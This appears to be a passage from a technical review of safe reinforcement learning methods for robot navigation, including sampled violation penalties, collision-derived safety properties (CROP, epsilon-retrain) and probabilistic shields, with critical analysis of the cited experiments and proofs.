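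Marchesini and colleagues trained four versions of PPO in these arenas, each with ten random seeds. One had no safety signal, one lost 1 point per collision, and one received the sampled penalty. The fourth was Lagrangian PPO, which adjusts a multiplier to keep the average cost below a threshold. They set that threshold to the average cost of the version with the collision penalty.

Plain PPO reached the most targets and had the most collisions. Lagrangian PPO mostly met its threshold, but it reached the fewest targets and never learned to navigate well among moving obstacles. The agent with the sampled penalty matched or beat the one with the collision penalty on both targets and collisions. Its violation rate at the end of training was also about 2.2% lower with fixed obstacles and about 4.6% lower with moving ones.

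The researchers then ran ProVe on the trained policies. They printed the results without a unit, as numbers such as 0.25 and 0.49. These must be fractions. If they were percentages, the average gap between the two penalties would be only a few hundredths of a percentage point, far too small to fit the reported improvements. Converted to percentages, the violation rates are:

| Obstacles and forbidden action | Plain PPO | Collision penalty | Sampled penalty | Lagrangian PPO |
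|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, forward | 25% | 27% | 23% | 19% |
| Fixed, left | 49% | 50% | 46% | 43% |
| Fixed, right | 50% | 44% | 42% | 55% |
| Moving, forward | 24% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| Moving, left | 36% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Moving, right | 40% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

The sampled penalty had the lowest average in both arenas, at 37% with fixed obstacles and 10% with moving ones. Lagrangian PPO averaged 39% and 12%, but it did better than the sampled penalty on three of the six checks. The largest difference was for driving forward among moving obstacles, where Lagrangian PPO's rate was 8% and the sampled penalty's was 22%. The results with fixed obstacles are inconclusive, because the averages differed by at most 4 points while the results for single properties often varied by 10 points or more between seeds. Among moving obstacles, both penalties clearly reduced unsafe turns compared with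 plain PPO, but they differed little from each other.

The clearest advantage appeared in a larger arena that the agents had not seen during training. It measured 6 m by 6 m and mixed fixed and moving obstacles. Marchesini and colleagues tested the best model from each seed:

| Method | Targets reached | Collisions | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7% |
| Collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2% |
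| Sampled penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8% |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5% |

The agent with the sampled penalty had about 2.3 collisions per target reached, compared with 4.0 for the collision penalty, 5.2 for plain PPO and 7.3 for Lagrangian PPO. Its total number of collisions was about the same as Lagrangian PPO's, since the difference of 0.3 is well within the variation between seeds, but it reached three times as many targets.

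### The 2025 experiments

In the later experiments, the robot had 22 distance sensors, and properties built from its own collisions replaced the handwritten ones. The idea of building properties from collisions came from a 2023 paper in which Marzari and colleagues had already used the sampled penalty, with 10,000 points. The later experiments also added two competing methods, RCPO and P3O. RCPO adds a cost penalty to the reward and adjusts the penalty's weight with a Lagrangian multiplier. P3O bases its penalty on the gap between the estimated cost and a threshold.

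With fixed obstacles, the sampled penalty again produced the most successful agent, and its final violation rate was 1.3 to 4.5 percentage points lower than those of the other methods. With moving obstacles, the rate was 0.3 to 2.0 points lower. Marzari mistakenly converts these differences into collisions, reporting 4.5 points as 1,350 fewer collisions. He multiplies the percentage by 30,000, the number of inputs sampled for three properties, so the 1,350 are decisions on artificial sensor readings rather than crashes.

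He also observes that all the methods ended with similar collision costs in the fixed arena, although their violation rates differed. He takes this as evidence that collision counts miss part of the danger. He may be right, since a policy can have flaws that a particular arena rarely exposes. But the result also means that the lower violation rate did little to reduce collisions in that arena.

The most important result for safety during training is that, with fixed obstacles, the agent with the sampled penalty reduced collisions and violations more slowly than its competitors, even though it did best in the end. Marzari explains that the agent first has to experience different kinds of unsafe behaviour to build its properties. This delay is harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot it would mean more crashes early in training.

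A formal check of the best final models found much lower violation rates than in 2023. With fixed obstacles, the four best methods were nearly tied, averaging 1.01% for the sampled penalty, 1.08% for Lagrangian PPO, 1.10% for P3O and 1.14% for RCPO, while the collision penalty averaged 2.93%. The researchers had also made the boxes for these properties smaller, so better training does not explain the drop from the 37% reported in 2023. For the rule against turning right, Lagrangian PPO had a violation rate of 0.5% and the sampled penalty 1.81%. Marzari found that the Lagrangian agent avoided this violation by staying where it was, which kept it from its target.

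With moving obstacles, all the averages were below 0.2%, and the sampled penalty had the lowest at 0.03%. In the unseen arena, the agent trained with the sampled penalty reached 8.8 targets with 1.8 collisions, while the agent with the collision penalty reached 8.4 with 2.4. Lagrangian PPO reached only 4.0 targets with 2.1 collisions. The differences in collisions are too small to rank the methods, given the variation between seeds.

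The sampled penalty also gave the best balance of reward and cost on three standard simulated tasks, with a rolling ball, a car and a running robot. The researchers then transferred policies to a real TurtleBot3. When the path ahead looked clear, the Lagrangian agent tended to take the shortest route and clip the corners of obstacles, while the agent with the sampled penalty took a longer, safer path. They showed this in a video but did not report collision rates for the real robot.

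### The case for the penalty

Marchesini and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint because a penalty needs no second network to predict costs, needs no extra steps in the environment, and does not exclude any policies in advance. They argue that it can therefore leave the best policy unchanged, but concede that this is not true of navigation, where avoiding obstacles changes the best route. In the 2025 experiments, collecting properties and estimating violations added at most 30% to the training time of plain PPO, roughly as much as the extra networks added in the competing methods.

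The penalty creates a theoretical problem. In an MDP, the reward depends on the state and the action, but this penalty also depends on the current weights. The penalty for the same collision can be 0.9 early in training and 0.1 later, so the reward changes for reasons the agent cannot observe. Marzari tested a known remedy, which adds the training step and the policy's output parameters to the agent's input. The agent learned more slowly with these extra inputs, so the main experiments leave them out.

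### Whether this is verification

The estimate is closer to testing than to verification, although both papers have a form of "verifying" in their titles and Marzari and colleagues call it "approximate verification" in their summary. The method is not sound, and Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate does not formally guarantee the policy's behaviour. The 2025 bound is a real improvement because it makes the size of the likely error explicit, but it still limits only the share of bad inputs in a region that somebody has chosen.

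The estimate also cannot stop the agent from acting. Even if every sampled point is a violation, the robot carries out its next action and training continues with a larger penalty. ProVe formally verifies the policies only after training, and it found violations under every method. A developer could use those results to reject a policy, but the penalty does not ensure that any policy will pass.

The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. They say it remains unclear how to guarantee safety while an agent learns without a model of its environment, whether with constrained algorithms or their own. Writing properties by hand requires knowledge of the robot and its task, which may be unavailable for robots with complicated dynamics. The method also works only when the input is a short list of numbers, such as distance readings. Random changes to a camera image mostly produce noise rather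 than a picture of the same room with the wall slightly closer, so a sample of altered images would be a poor guide to how the policy behaves near a real obstacle.

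## Turning the agent's own collisions into new safety properties

The sampled penalty covers only the situations described by its list of properties. Earlier work on navigation robots used three to five handwritten rules, but a robot meets far more situations than those rules cover. If it crashes in a state outside every box, the trainer has no box to sample, so the crash adds nothing to the penalty.

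Marchesini and colleagues partly filled this gap by generating one extra property, with a fixed-size box, after each unsafe state. They left open how to collect and refine such properties during training. In their 2023 navigation paper, Marzari and colleagues proposed a method for this called Collection and Refinement of Online Properties (CROP), which builds the whole list of properties from the robot's collisions and merges those that describe similar situations.

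### From a collision to a property

When the cost signal reports a collision at step t, the trainer does the following:

1. It takes the previous state, sₜ₋₁, and the action the robot chose there, aₜ₋₁.
2. It draws a small box at that state, with the interval [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ] for each input xᵢ.
3. It creates a property that forbids aₜ₋₁ everywhere in the box.
4. It compares this property with the stored ones that forbid the same action. If it finds a similar one, it merges the two. Otherwise, it stores the new property separately.
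5. It estimates by sampling how often the current policy violates the stored properties, and subtracts the result from the reward.

Each interval extends only downwards from the recorded value. This makes sense for distance sensors, because a lower reading means a closer obstacle. That reason doesn't apply to the target's heading, where a lower number is just a different direction.

The printed pseudocode would never store a property, because it adds new properties only inside a loop over the stored ones, and the store is empty at the start of each episode. The loop also skips every stored property whose box does not already contain the new state, which would leave very little to merge. The paper's worked example of a merge has intervals up to 0.45 wide, so Marzari and colleagues almost certainly intended the steps above.

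### What happens in a merge

Two properties count as different if, for at least one input, both of these conditions hold:

- one of the two intervals lies entirely inside a danger range ψ
- the gap between the intervals is larger than a threshold β

In the paper's example, ψ is [0, 0.09] and β is 0.1. A collision with an obstacle on the far left therefore stays separate from one where the left side is clear. If neither interval lies in the danger range, the difference between them has no effect under the rule, however large it is.

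Suppose ε is 0.05 and the small robot with five distance sensors collides twice while driving forward. In collision A, the obstacle is directly ahead. In collision B, it is in front of the neighbouring sensor, x₁.

| Input | Collision A | Collision B | Merged box |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | [0.85, 0.90] | [0.25, 0.30] | [0.25, 0.90] |
| x₁ | [0.09, 0.14] | [0, 0.05] | [0, 0.14] |
| x₂ (ahead) | [0, 0.05] | [0.09, 0.14] | [0, 0.14] |
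| x₃ | [0.55, 0.60] | [0.85, 0.90] | [0.55, 0.90] |
| x₄ | [0.90, 0.95] | [0.70, 0.75] | [0.70, 0.95] |
| x₅ (target distance) | [0.55, 0.60] | [0.35, 0.40] | [0.35, 0.60] |
| x₆ (target heading) | [0.25, 0.30] | [−0.55, −0.50] | [−0.55, 0.30] |

The two properties count as similar because the intervals for x₁ and x₂ are only 0.04 apart and no other interval lies in the danger range. The trainer merges them by taking the smaller lower bound and the larger upper bound for each input.

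The merged box contains many states that were in neither original box, such as one where x₁ and x₂ are both 0.12. Both readings are above 0.05, the distance the robot needs at full speed, so it could safely drive forward for one more step, but the merged property forbids it. The same problem arises in the 41% of the merged box where every sensor reads more than 0.05.

The merged box is also about 300,000 times as large as either original, so nearly all the sampled points lie outside both. This may not hurt learning, since Marchesini and colleagues got better results with wide boxes than with narrow ones. However, wrongly prohibiting an action can make the penalty too high and the robot too cautious.

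Merging also weakens the similarity test. The merged interval for x₂ is [0, 0.14], which no longer fits inside the danger range. Suppose a third collision has x₁ = 0.05 and x₂ = 0.60, with the other inputs as in collision B. It would count as different from collision A but similar to the merged property. A second merge would then extend the interval for x₂ to 0.60.

Marzari and colleagues empty the store at the start of each episode to keep it from growing too large, so the penalty reflects only the current episode's collisions. If the policy returns to an old mistake, the penalty doesn't reflect it until the robot crashes that way again. Merging also requires several collisions in one episode, so it works only where a crash doesn't end the episode, as in the simulated arenas they used.

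### Results in navigation

The simulated robot had 21 distance readings covering all directions, two inputs for the target and six possible actions, including standing still. Marzari and colleagues trained it in one arena with fixed obstacles and another with moving ones. They compared CROP against a fixed collision penalty, a sampled penalty that used handwritten properties, and Lagrangian PPO. They ran each method ten times.

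With fixed obstacles, CROP reached the most targets. Its violation rate at the end of training was 5.87 percentage points lower than with the collision penalty, but only 0.09 points lower than with handwritten properties. With moving obstacles, its violation rate was 5.6 and 2.0 points lower than with the other two methods, and its success and collision figures were similar or better. The paper equates these differences to as many as 11,740 fewer collisions, but these are again decisions at sampled points, not crashes.

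After training, the researchers formally checked all the policies against the same five handwritten properties. They printed these sums of the five violation rates:

| Arena | CROP | Handwritten properties | Lagrangian PPO | Collision penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | 1.66 | 1.83 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| Fixed obstacles | 1.74 | 1.89 | 2.22 | 2.58 |

The caption gives the rates as percentages, but they are similar in size to the fractions in the companion paper by Marchesini and colleagues. If they are fractions too, the CROP policies still violated each property on about a third of its region, on average.

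CROP had the lowest total in both arenas, even though its agents had not trained on these five rules. But the handwritten properties did better on the two rules about turning. With fixed obstacles, their rates were 0.35 on both, compared with 0.38 and 0.42 for CROP. With moving obstacles, they were 0.41 and 0.39, compared with 0.45 and 0.43. CROP did better on the other three rules, including the one about driving forward. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the table does not clearly show which method is better.

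The results differed much more in an unseen arena. The agents trained with handwritten properties reached 8.2 targets on average, close to CROP's 8.8, but their mean cost was 84.9, compared with 1.8 for CROP. Even the fixed collision penalty, which uses no properties, came close to CROP's cost.

Marzari and colleagues attribute CROP's advantage to its larger and more relevant set of properties. They may be right, since an agent that incurs no cost for crashes outside the handwritten boxes has little reason to avoid them. However, this does not explain why the agents trained with handwritten properties did nearly as well as CROP in the arena with fixed obstacles. The robot can also stay in contact with an obstacle and incur a cost at every step, so a few long contacts could account for much of the 84.9. The comparison needs repeating in other unseen arenas before it is strong evidence against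 handwritten properties.

### Restarting from past failures

CROP uses a collision to calculate a penalty. Marzari, Donti and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, use it to decide where the agent should practise. After each violation, their method stores a small box around the previous state, which they call a retrain area. When an episode ends, the next one starts in a randomly chosen retrain area with probability ε, and otherwise at a random point in the whole state space. (This ε is a probability, not the width of a box.)

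With a retrain area, the agent starts near its earlier failure and learns from the ordinary reward, which includes a small penalty for violations. The area does not record which action to avoid. Retrain areas remain in the store from one episode to the next.

The similarity test is much stricter than CROP's. Two areas merge only if, for every input, their lower bounds differ by at most β and so do their upper bounds. With β set to 0.03, the two collisions in the example above would stay separate. A merged area can still contain states that were in neither original area, but each reading in those states is within 0.03 of the original ranges for that input.

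In the 2024 version of the paper, Marzari, Liu and colleagues store at most 500 areas. They start the probability ε at 1 and lower it steadily to 0.5 over the first three quarters of training, so half the episodes still start in retrain areas at the end. This conflicts with the theoretical argument in the same version, which relies on ε shrinking to zero so that the agent does not get stuck with a poor distribution of starting states.

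The method needs a simulator that can place the agent in a chosen state. With a physical robot, someone would have to put the robot back in front of the obstacle it had just hit, deliberately exposing it to more danger.

### What the improvement guarantee covers

Marzari and colleagues prove that restarting in this way preserves a guarantee known as monotonic improvement. The original result comes from Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that limits each policy update more strictly. For an old policy π and a new policy π′, it gives a lower bound on the new expected return J:

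J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C·D, where C = 4kγ/(1 − γ)²

L(π′) estimates the new return using the states that the old policy visits. D measures how much the action probabilities change in the state where they change most. The constant k is the largest amount by which any action is better or worse than the old policy's average in the same state. If the policy stays the same, D is zero and the right-hand side equals the old return. An update that raises the right-hand side therefore also raises the true return.

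The paper misprints the denominator of C as 1 − γ², although an earlier equation has the correct form. With γ = 0.99, the misprint would make the correction for changing the policy 199 times too small.

The new proof applies the bound separately to episodes that start normally and those that start in retrain areas, then averages the two. Because the retrain areas are part of the state space, the largest advantage for episodes that start there cannot exceed the largest advantage overall. The combined bound is therefore at least as tight as the original.

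This guarantee covers only reward. A policy can earn more reward while violating a safety property more often, and the bound does not limit violations during any particular run. The guarantee also applies to the return averaged over the mixture of starting states, so the return from ordinary starting states could fall while the average rises.

The guarantee doesn't fully apply to the algorithms in the experiments either. TRPO only approximates the procedure in the theorem, and PPO relaxes it further. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not hold for most practical deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

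### Speed limits, a power grid and navigation

The experiments covered four simulated tasks, with 50 runs per method on each. In two, a one-legged "hopper" and a two-legged "cheetah" had to run forward without exceeding speed limits of about 0.74 and 3.21 metres per second, respectively. In the third, an agent had to manage generators in a power grid and stay within the grid's operating limits. In the fourth, a robot had to navigate without a map.

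In the running tasks, restarting made PPO and TRPO break the speed limit much less often, but it also lowered their reward, because these tasks give more reward for running faster. A guarantee of rising reward is therefore little assurance of safety.

In the power grid, both algorithms became safer and learned from less experience. In navigation, PPO ended with a lower collision cost and a higher reward. TRPO's reward also rose, but its collision cost stayed about the same.

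The researchers also added restarts to Lagrangian versions of both algorithms. They measured the share of training steps on which the agents violated their constraint:

| Method | Hopper | Cheetah | Power grid | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian PPO | 57% | 33% | 44% | 46% |
| With restarts | 4% | 0% | 59% | 44% |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 51% | 17% | 58% | 64% |
| With restarts | 25% | 0% | 79% | 56% |

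The improvement in the running tasks is large, but the power-grid agents violated their constraint more often during training with restarts. Marzari and colleagues attribute this to retraining while the grid was unstable, and report that these agents eventually managed the grid better than the ordinary Lagrangian ones. At the end of training, all the Lagrangian agents met their cost thresholds, and those without restarts earned more reward in the running tasks.

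The researchers then used a formal verification tool to check the navigation policies in three retrain areas. The restarted agents had lower violation rates in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In the third area, for example, the rate fell from 0.59% to 0.22% with PPO, but rose from 0.8% to 1% with TRPO. All three areas came from the training of restarted agents, so those agents were more likely to have practised the situations tested. The paper calls these rates probabilities of colliding, but they are again shares of volume.

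In tests on a real TurtleBot3, the TRPO agent with restarts took longer but safer paths in a few difficult situations, including some with partly blocked sensors. The agent without restarts tended to drive straight and collide. The researchers did not report collision rates.

### What the collected properties leave out

A property learned from a failure cannot prevent the first failure, so neither CROP nor ε-retrain can be the only protection for a robot that could injure someone.

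Rare dangers may never enter the collection. If a dangerous situation arises in one in 10,000 episodes, the chance that it never arises in 1,200 episodes is 0.9999¹²⁰⁰, or about 89%. The collection also depends on the agent's behavior. A robot that always passes obstacles on the left learns little about the dangers of passing on the right, and a later update may make it pass on the right.

CROP always attributes a collision to the last action, so the safety property it generates can be misleading. If a robot is already too close to a wall to avoid it, the mistake came earlier and every action in that final state would lead to a crash, but CROP forbids only the one the robot chose. Marchesini and colleagues recognised this weakness in their generated properties and kept handwritten ones for states where several actions are unsafe. Similarly, if a moving obstacle hits a stationary robot, CROP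 forbids standing still in that situation, whether or not moving would have helped.

Both methods also assume that states near a failure are dangerous. Marzari and colleagues concede that this may be false for a power grid, where a small change in conditions can have a very different effect, so for that task they store the exact state instead of a box around it. This avoids unjustified generalisation at first, but the published rule for merging two nearby states would create a box again.

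Neither paper measures how much of the remaining danger its collection of properties covers. Marzari and colleagues report that CROP used more properties than the handwritten approach and that the number rose towards the end of training, but a long list can still miss an entire type of accident. A more direct test would record collisions in separate runs and count how many fall inside boxes collected earlier. For this test, CROP would first have to keep its properties between episodes.

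## Blocking unsafe actions with a known model of the environment

A shield can prevent even the first collision because it computes the consequences of an action from a model supplied before training starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning from earlier work on reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs. Its shield rules out violations altogether. Later shields allow a small probability of a violation, which turned out to be much harder to get right.

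### Before or after the agent's choice

Before each action, a pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A "masked" version of PPO accepts this list and gives every other action a probability of zero.

A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. This works with any learning algorithm, and with a finished policy that never trained with a shield. If the agent ranks its actions, the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one. Otherwise it needs a rule for choosing the replacement, such as always braking.

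When the shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm has to credit the reward to the action that earned it. If the robot chose to drive forward and the shield turned it left, Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the left turn. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider giving the rejected action either a penalty or the same reward as its replacement. Neither option ensures that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

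### Rules in temporal logic

Many safety rules concern the order of events, so a list of forbidden states cannot express them. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

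They write these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The rule about closing the valve is:

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. Shields use only the part of the logic that expresses safety properties. Goodall and colleagues explain that this part excludes the operator "eventually".

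A program translates the formula into a monitor, a small state machine that processes the run step by step and stores only what is needed to check the rule. For the valve, it stores the current setting and how long ago it changed. The designer then combines the monitor with the model of the environment, so that each combined state records both the water level and the monitor's memory. Breaking the rule now means reaching an unsafe combined state, so one algorithm can handle every rule of this kind.

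For the tank, the combined model has 602 states. The resulting shield does not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could then fill the tank to 100. This limit follows from the combined model and is not written into the rules. The agent's task is to save energy, but the shield does not require information about how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level.

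### Working backwards from a crash

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a delivery drone on a grid with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F. A southwest wind can push the drone off course. If the drone flies north from cell 3A, it reaches 3B, or 4B if there is a gust. If it flies east from 3A, it reaches 4A, or 4B if there is a gust.

An absolute shield, which allows no risk, ignores how likely the gusts are. It treats the wind as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome for the drone, which turns the MDP into a two-player game called a safety game.

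Suppose that a building fills column 5 from row A to row D, that the air above it is clear, and that the drone can fly only north or east. The calculation starts with the four cells of the building. In each round it adds every cell from which the wind can push the drone into the set whichever action the drone picks:

1. The first round adds 4A, 4B and 4C. From 4C, for example, flying north may end in 5D, and flying east hits the building with or without a gust.
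2. The second round adds 3A and 3B. From 3B, either action may end in 4C.
3. The third round adds 2A, since either action may end in 3B.
4. The fourth round adds nothing, so the calculation stops.

The six added cells are dangerous, although the drone has not yet hit anything there. If it flies north from 2A and the wind pushes it every time, it passes through the free cells 3B and 4C and crashes into the building at 5D.

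The remaining free cells form the winning region. From each of them, at least one action keeps the drone inside the region whatever the wind does, and the shield allows every such action and blocks the rest. In 1A, it allows north, which leads to 1B or 2B, and blocks east, which could lead to 2A. Computing the region takes time proportional to the size of the model. The region also depends on the available actions. A drone that could also move west might escape from some of the six cells.

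### Why the guarantee holds from the first step

If the drone is in the winning region and carries out an allowed action, its next cell is also in the winning region. So a drone that starts there stays there for the whole run. This argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the guarantee holds from the first step of training. It also covers PPO's random exploratory actions, because the shield checks each action after PPO samples it.

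Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no run with their shields breaks the rules, and that the shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation that no later choice would reliably prevent.

Both proofs require the model to be conservative: it must include everything the real environment can do. It may include more, but the shield then blocks more actions. If the real environment does something the model excludes, the construction counts the game as won, and the shield permits every action from then on. Könighofer and colleagues advise designers to prepare a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as landing the drone or allowing only the least risky action.

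### When some risk is unavoidable

An absolute shield ignores probability, so it treats a one-in-a-million gust the same as a daily one. If every action carries some tiny risk, there is no winning region, and so no shield. Even where a shield exists, it can make the agent less efficient. In a second demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, the wind displaced the drone with a probability of 5% at each step. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour around a building. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, a little further from the walls than the unshielded drone.

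Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield for such cases. For each action a, they calculate r(a), the probability of a violation if the agent takes a now and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if

δ·r(a) ≤ r(safest action)

The designer picks δ between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a risk of 2% and δ is 0.5, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 4%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every risky action for any δ above zero, as an absolute shield would.

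Könighofer and colleagues use a four-step example to show a problem with the phrase "as safely as possible". At each step the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which fails with probability 0.1. The designer wants the probability of failure over all four steps to be at most 0.1. A policy that takes B once meets this limit.

Suppose the shield judges each step afresh against the limit. At the first step, B followed by three harmless actions has a total risk of 0.1, so the shield allows it. If the agent survives, the first B is in the past, and the same calculation again gives 0.1 for the next one. An agent that takes B every time therefore never meets any resistance, and it fails with a probability of

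1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

This is more than three times the limit. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can defeat their shield. They mention a stricter test that assumes the worst later behaviour instead of the best, but it can leave the agent with no allowed actions. In this example, even A would fail the stricter test at the first step, because three later B's would bring the risk to 0.27.

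### Carrying a risk budget

The step-by-step shield fails because it has no record of the risk the agent has already taken. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds this record to the state. Each state s is paired with a bound q, the largest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that the agent is still allowed from there. A run starts with q equal to the designer's limit p.

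With each action a, the agent also has to set a budget q(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. Two conditions restrict its choice:

Σ P(s′ | s, a)·q(s′) ≤ q
q(s′) ≥ β(s′)

Here β(s′) is the smallest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from s′, or a slight overestimate, and it is 1 for unsafe states. The first condition keeps the average of the new budgets within the old budget. The second prevents the agent from committing to a safety level that no policy can achieve.

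In the four-step example, the agent starts with q = 0.1. If it takes B, the unsafe state needs a budget of 1 and has a probability of 0.1, so the first condition becomes

0.1·1 + 0.9·q(next) ≤ 0.1

After the agent takes B, the budget for the next step must be 0. A second B would need at least 0.1, so the shield blocks it. If the agent takes A first, it keeps the whole 0.1 and can use B later. It can use B once, at any of the four steps, for a total risk of 0.1.

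With a limit of 0.2, the budget after the first B is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. This is slightly more than 0.2 − 0.1 because only 90% of runs get this far. A second B reduces the budget to about 0.012, which is too little to take B a third time with certainty. But the agent may still take B with a probability of about 12%, which brings the total risk to exactly 0.2. The method allows such mixtures of two actions because part of the budget would sometimes go unused without them.

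### The theorem and its assumptions

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that chooses actions from the current state and budget reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, the claim is true because an unsafe state always has a budget of 1. If the claim is true for n steps, the risk over n + 1 steps is at most the average of the next budgets, which the first condition keeps at or below q. The proof does not require the policy to stay fixed, so the bound still holds if training changes the weights mid-run.

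A companion theorem shows that if β is exact, the best policy under the shield achieves as much reward as the best policy that stays within the limit. If β is an overestimate, the reward under the shield approaches this optimum as β becomes more accurate, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p. A late failure counts as much toward the limit as an early one, unlike in the many constrained algorithms that use discounted costs.

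The theorem assumes a finite number of states and known probabilities for everything that affects safety. It also assumes that the smallest achievable risk at the start is at most p. Value iteration, the usual method for computing β, approaches the true values from below, and a shield based on an underestimate could allow actions that are too risky. The researchers therefore use interval iteration, which also approaches the true values from above and so gives an upper bound.

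The limit p applies to each episode, so a long training period can still contain failures. One experiment had a 5% limit, 25,000 training steps and episodes of at most 100 steps. That makes at least 250 episodes, in which the theorem permits an average of 12 or 13 failures. With p = 0, the method is almost the same as the absolute shield.

### Experiments with the risk budget

The researchers trained PPO with this shield on six small tasks and compared it with plain PPO, Lagrangian PPO and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), another algorithm that limits expected cost. The tasks included a grid with bombs, a bridge over lava and a version of Pac-Man with one ghost. The permitted risk ranged from 0.1% to 5%.

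The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training on all tasks. It reached nearly the highest possible reward on the bomb and bridge tasks, and it outperformed both constrained algorithms on every task. Those algorithms learned to respect the limit but had trouble earning reward while doing so. The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO. On the bridge tasks it was much slower, because plain PPO took the short route past the lava.

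The comparison favours the shield because it had the true probabilities of every dangerous event from the start, while the constrained algorithms had to learn about danger from experience. The tasks were also small. Five had between 81 and 900 states, and Pac-Man had just over 100,000 even after the researchers removed the coins from the safety model.

### A shield sees only one branch

The risk budget requires more from the agent than an action because an ordinary probabilistic shield, which receives only the history of the run and the agent's current choice, cannot be both safe and permissive. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. A shield is safe if the shielded result respects the limit whatever policy the agent follows, and permissive if it never interferes with a policy that already respects the limit. An absolute shield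 has both properties.

Their proof uses a model with five states. A coin toss sends the agent left or right, and on each side it can take a harmless action or a fatal one, which always leads to failure. The probability of failure may be at most 50%. An agent that takes the fatal action on only one side stays within this limit, but one that takes it on both sides always fails. If the agent goes left and picks the fatal action, whether this is acceptable depends on what it would have done on the right, and the record of the current run doesn't contain that information. A shield that blocks the action may therefore interfere with a safe policy, while one that allows it on both sides lets the agent exceed the limit.

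The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids the dilemma because the agent has to divide its risk budget before the coin lands. It can reserve the entire budget for the left or for the right, but not for both. The drawback is that the agent has to learn how to divide the budget as well as how to act.

Heck and colleagues keep the ordinary interface but give up some permissiveness. An "optimistic" shield assumes that the agent would behave as safely as possible on every branch it did not take, so it would allow the fatal action after either result of the coin toss. A "pessimistic" shield, which assumes the worst about those branches, is safe, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than an absolute shield.

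Between these extremes are shields that Heck and colleagues call saturated, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed one more policy. For the coin toss, one such shield allows the fatal action only on the left. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they have no algorithm that computes a complete one directly. Instead, they approach one step by step, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through a log of the agent's past choices and add each choice if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still respects the limit.

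The shield can also grow in this way while the agent is learning, but only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it would allow the fatal action on the left after the agent went left, and on the right after the agent went right. Each version of the shield would be safe by itself, but an agent that always picked the fatal action would always fail.

The researchers tested these shields on small grid worlds and a power-management problem. The table gives the results for "greedy" agents that ignored safety. The step-by-step shield here allows any action whose risk is within a fixed amount of the safest action's.

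| Shield | Drone, limit 20%: risk | Drone: choices allowed | Power management, limit 5%: risk | Power management: choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Absolute | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 77.1% |
| Step-by-step | 24.0% | 100% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Grown from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% | 5.0% | 84.8% |
| Grown between episodes | 16.0% | 53.8% | 4.7% | 83.9% |

The step-by-step shield did nothing in either case, but on several other tasks it blocked as much as the absolute shield. The new shields kept within the limits and usually allowed more choices than the absolute one, although the gain was sometimes negligible. In a larger drone task with 87,000 states, the share of choices allowed to a randomly acting agent rose only from 76.2% to 76.5%. Even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second, so speed was not a serious obstacle.

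### Tempest

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a Python library for Tempest, a tool for computing shields in environments with chance events. The library connects Tempest to a learning program, whereas users of shields previously had to connect verification software by hand. The user supplies a model of the environment and a property, such as the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. Tempest calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training. The user then sets a threshold and wraps the training environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield.

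The user also has to write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. An error in this function would make the shield check the wrong state, and no proof about the model would reveal it. For simple grid worlds, the library generates a matching model automatically, so no translation is necessary.

In one demonstration, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, it earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. An unshielded agent also learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in. In another demonstration, an agent had to get past a patrolling opponent. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal and consistently avoided the opponent, whereas the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it.

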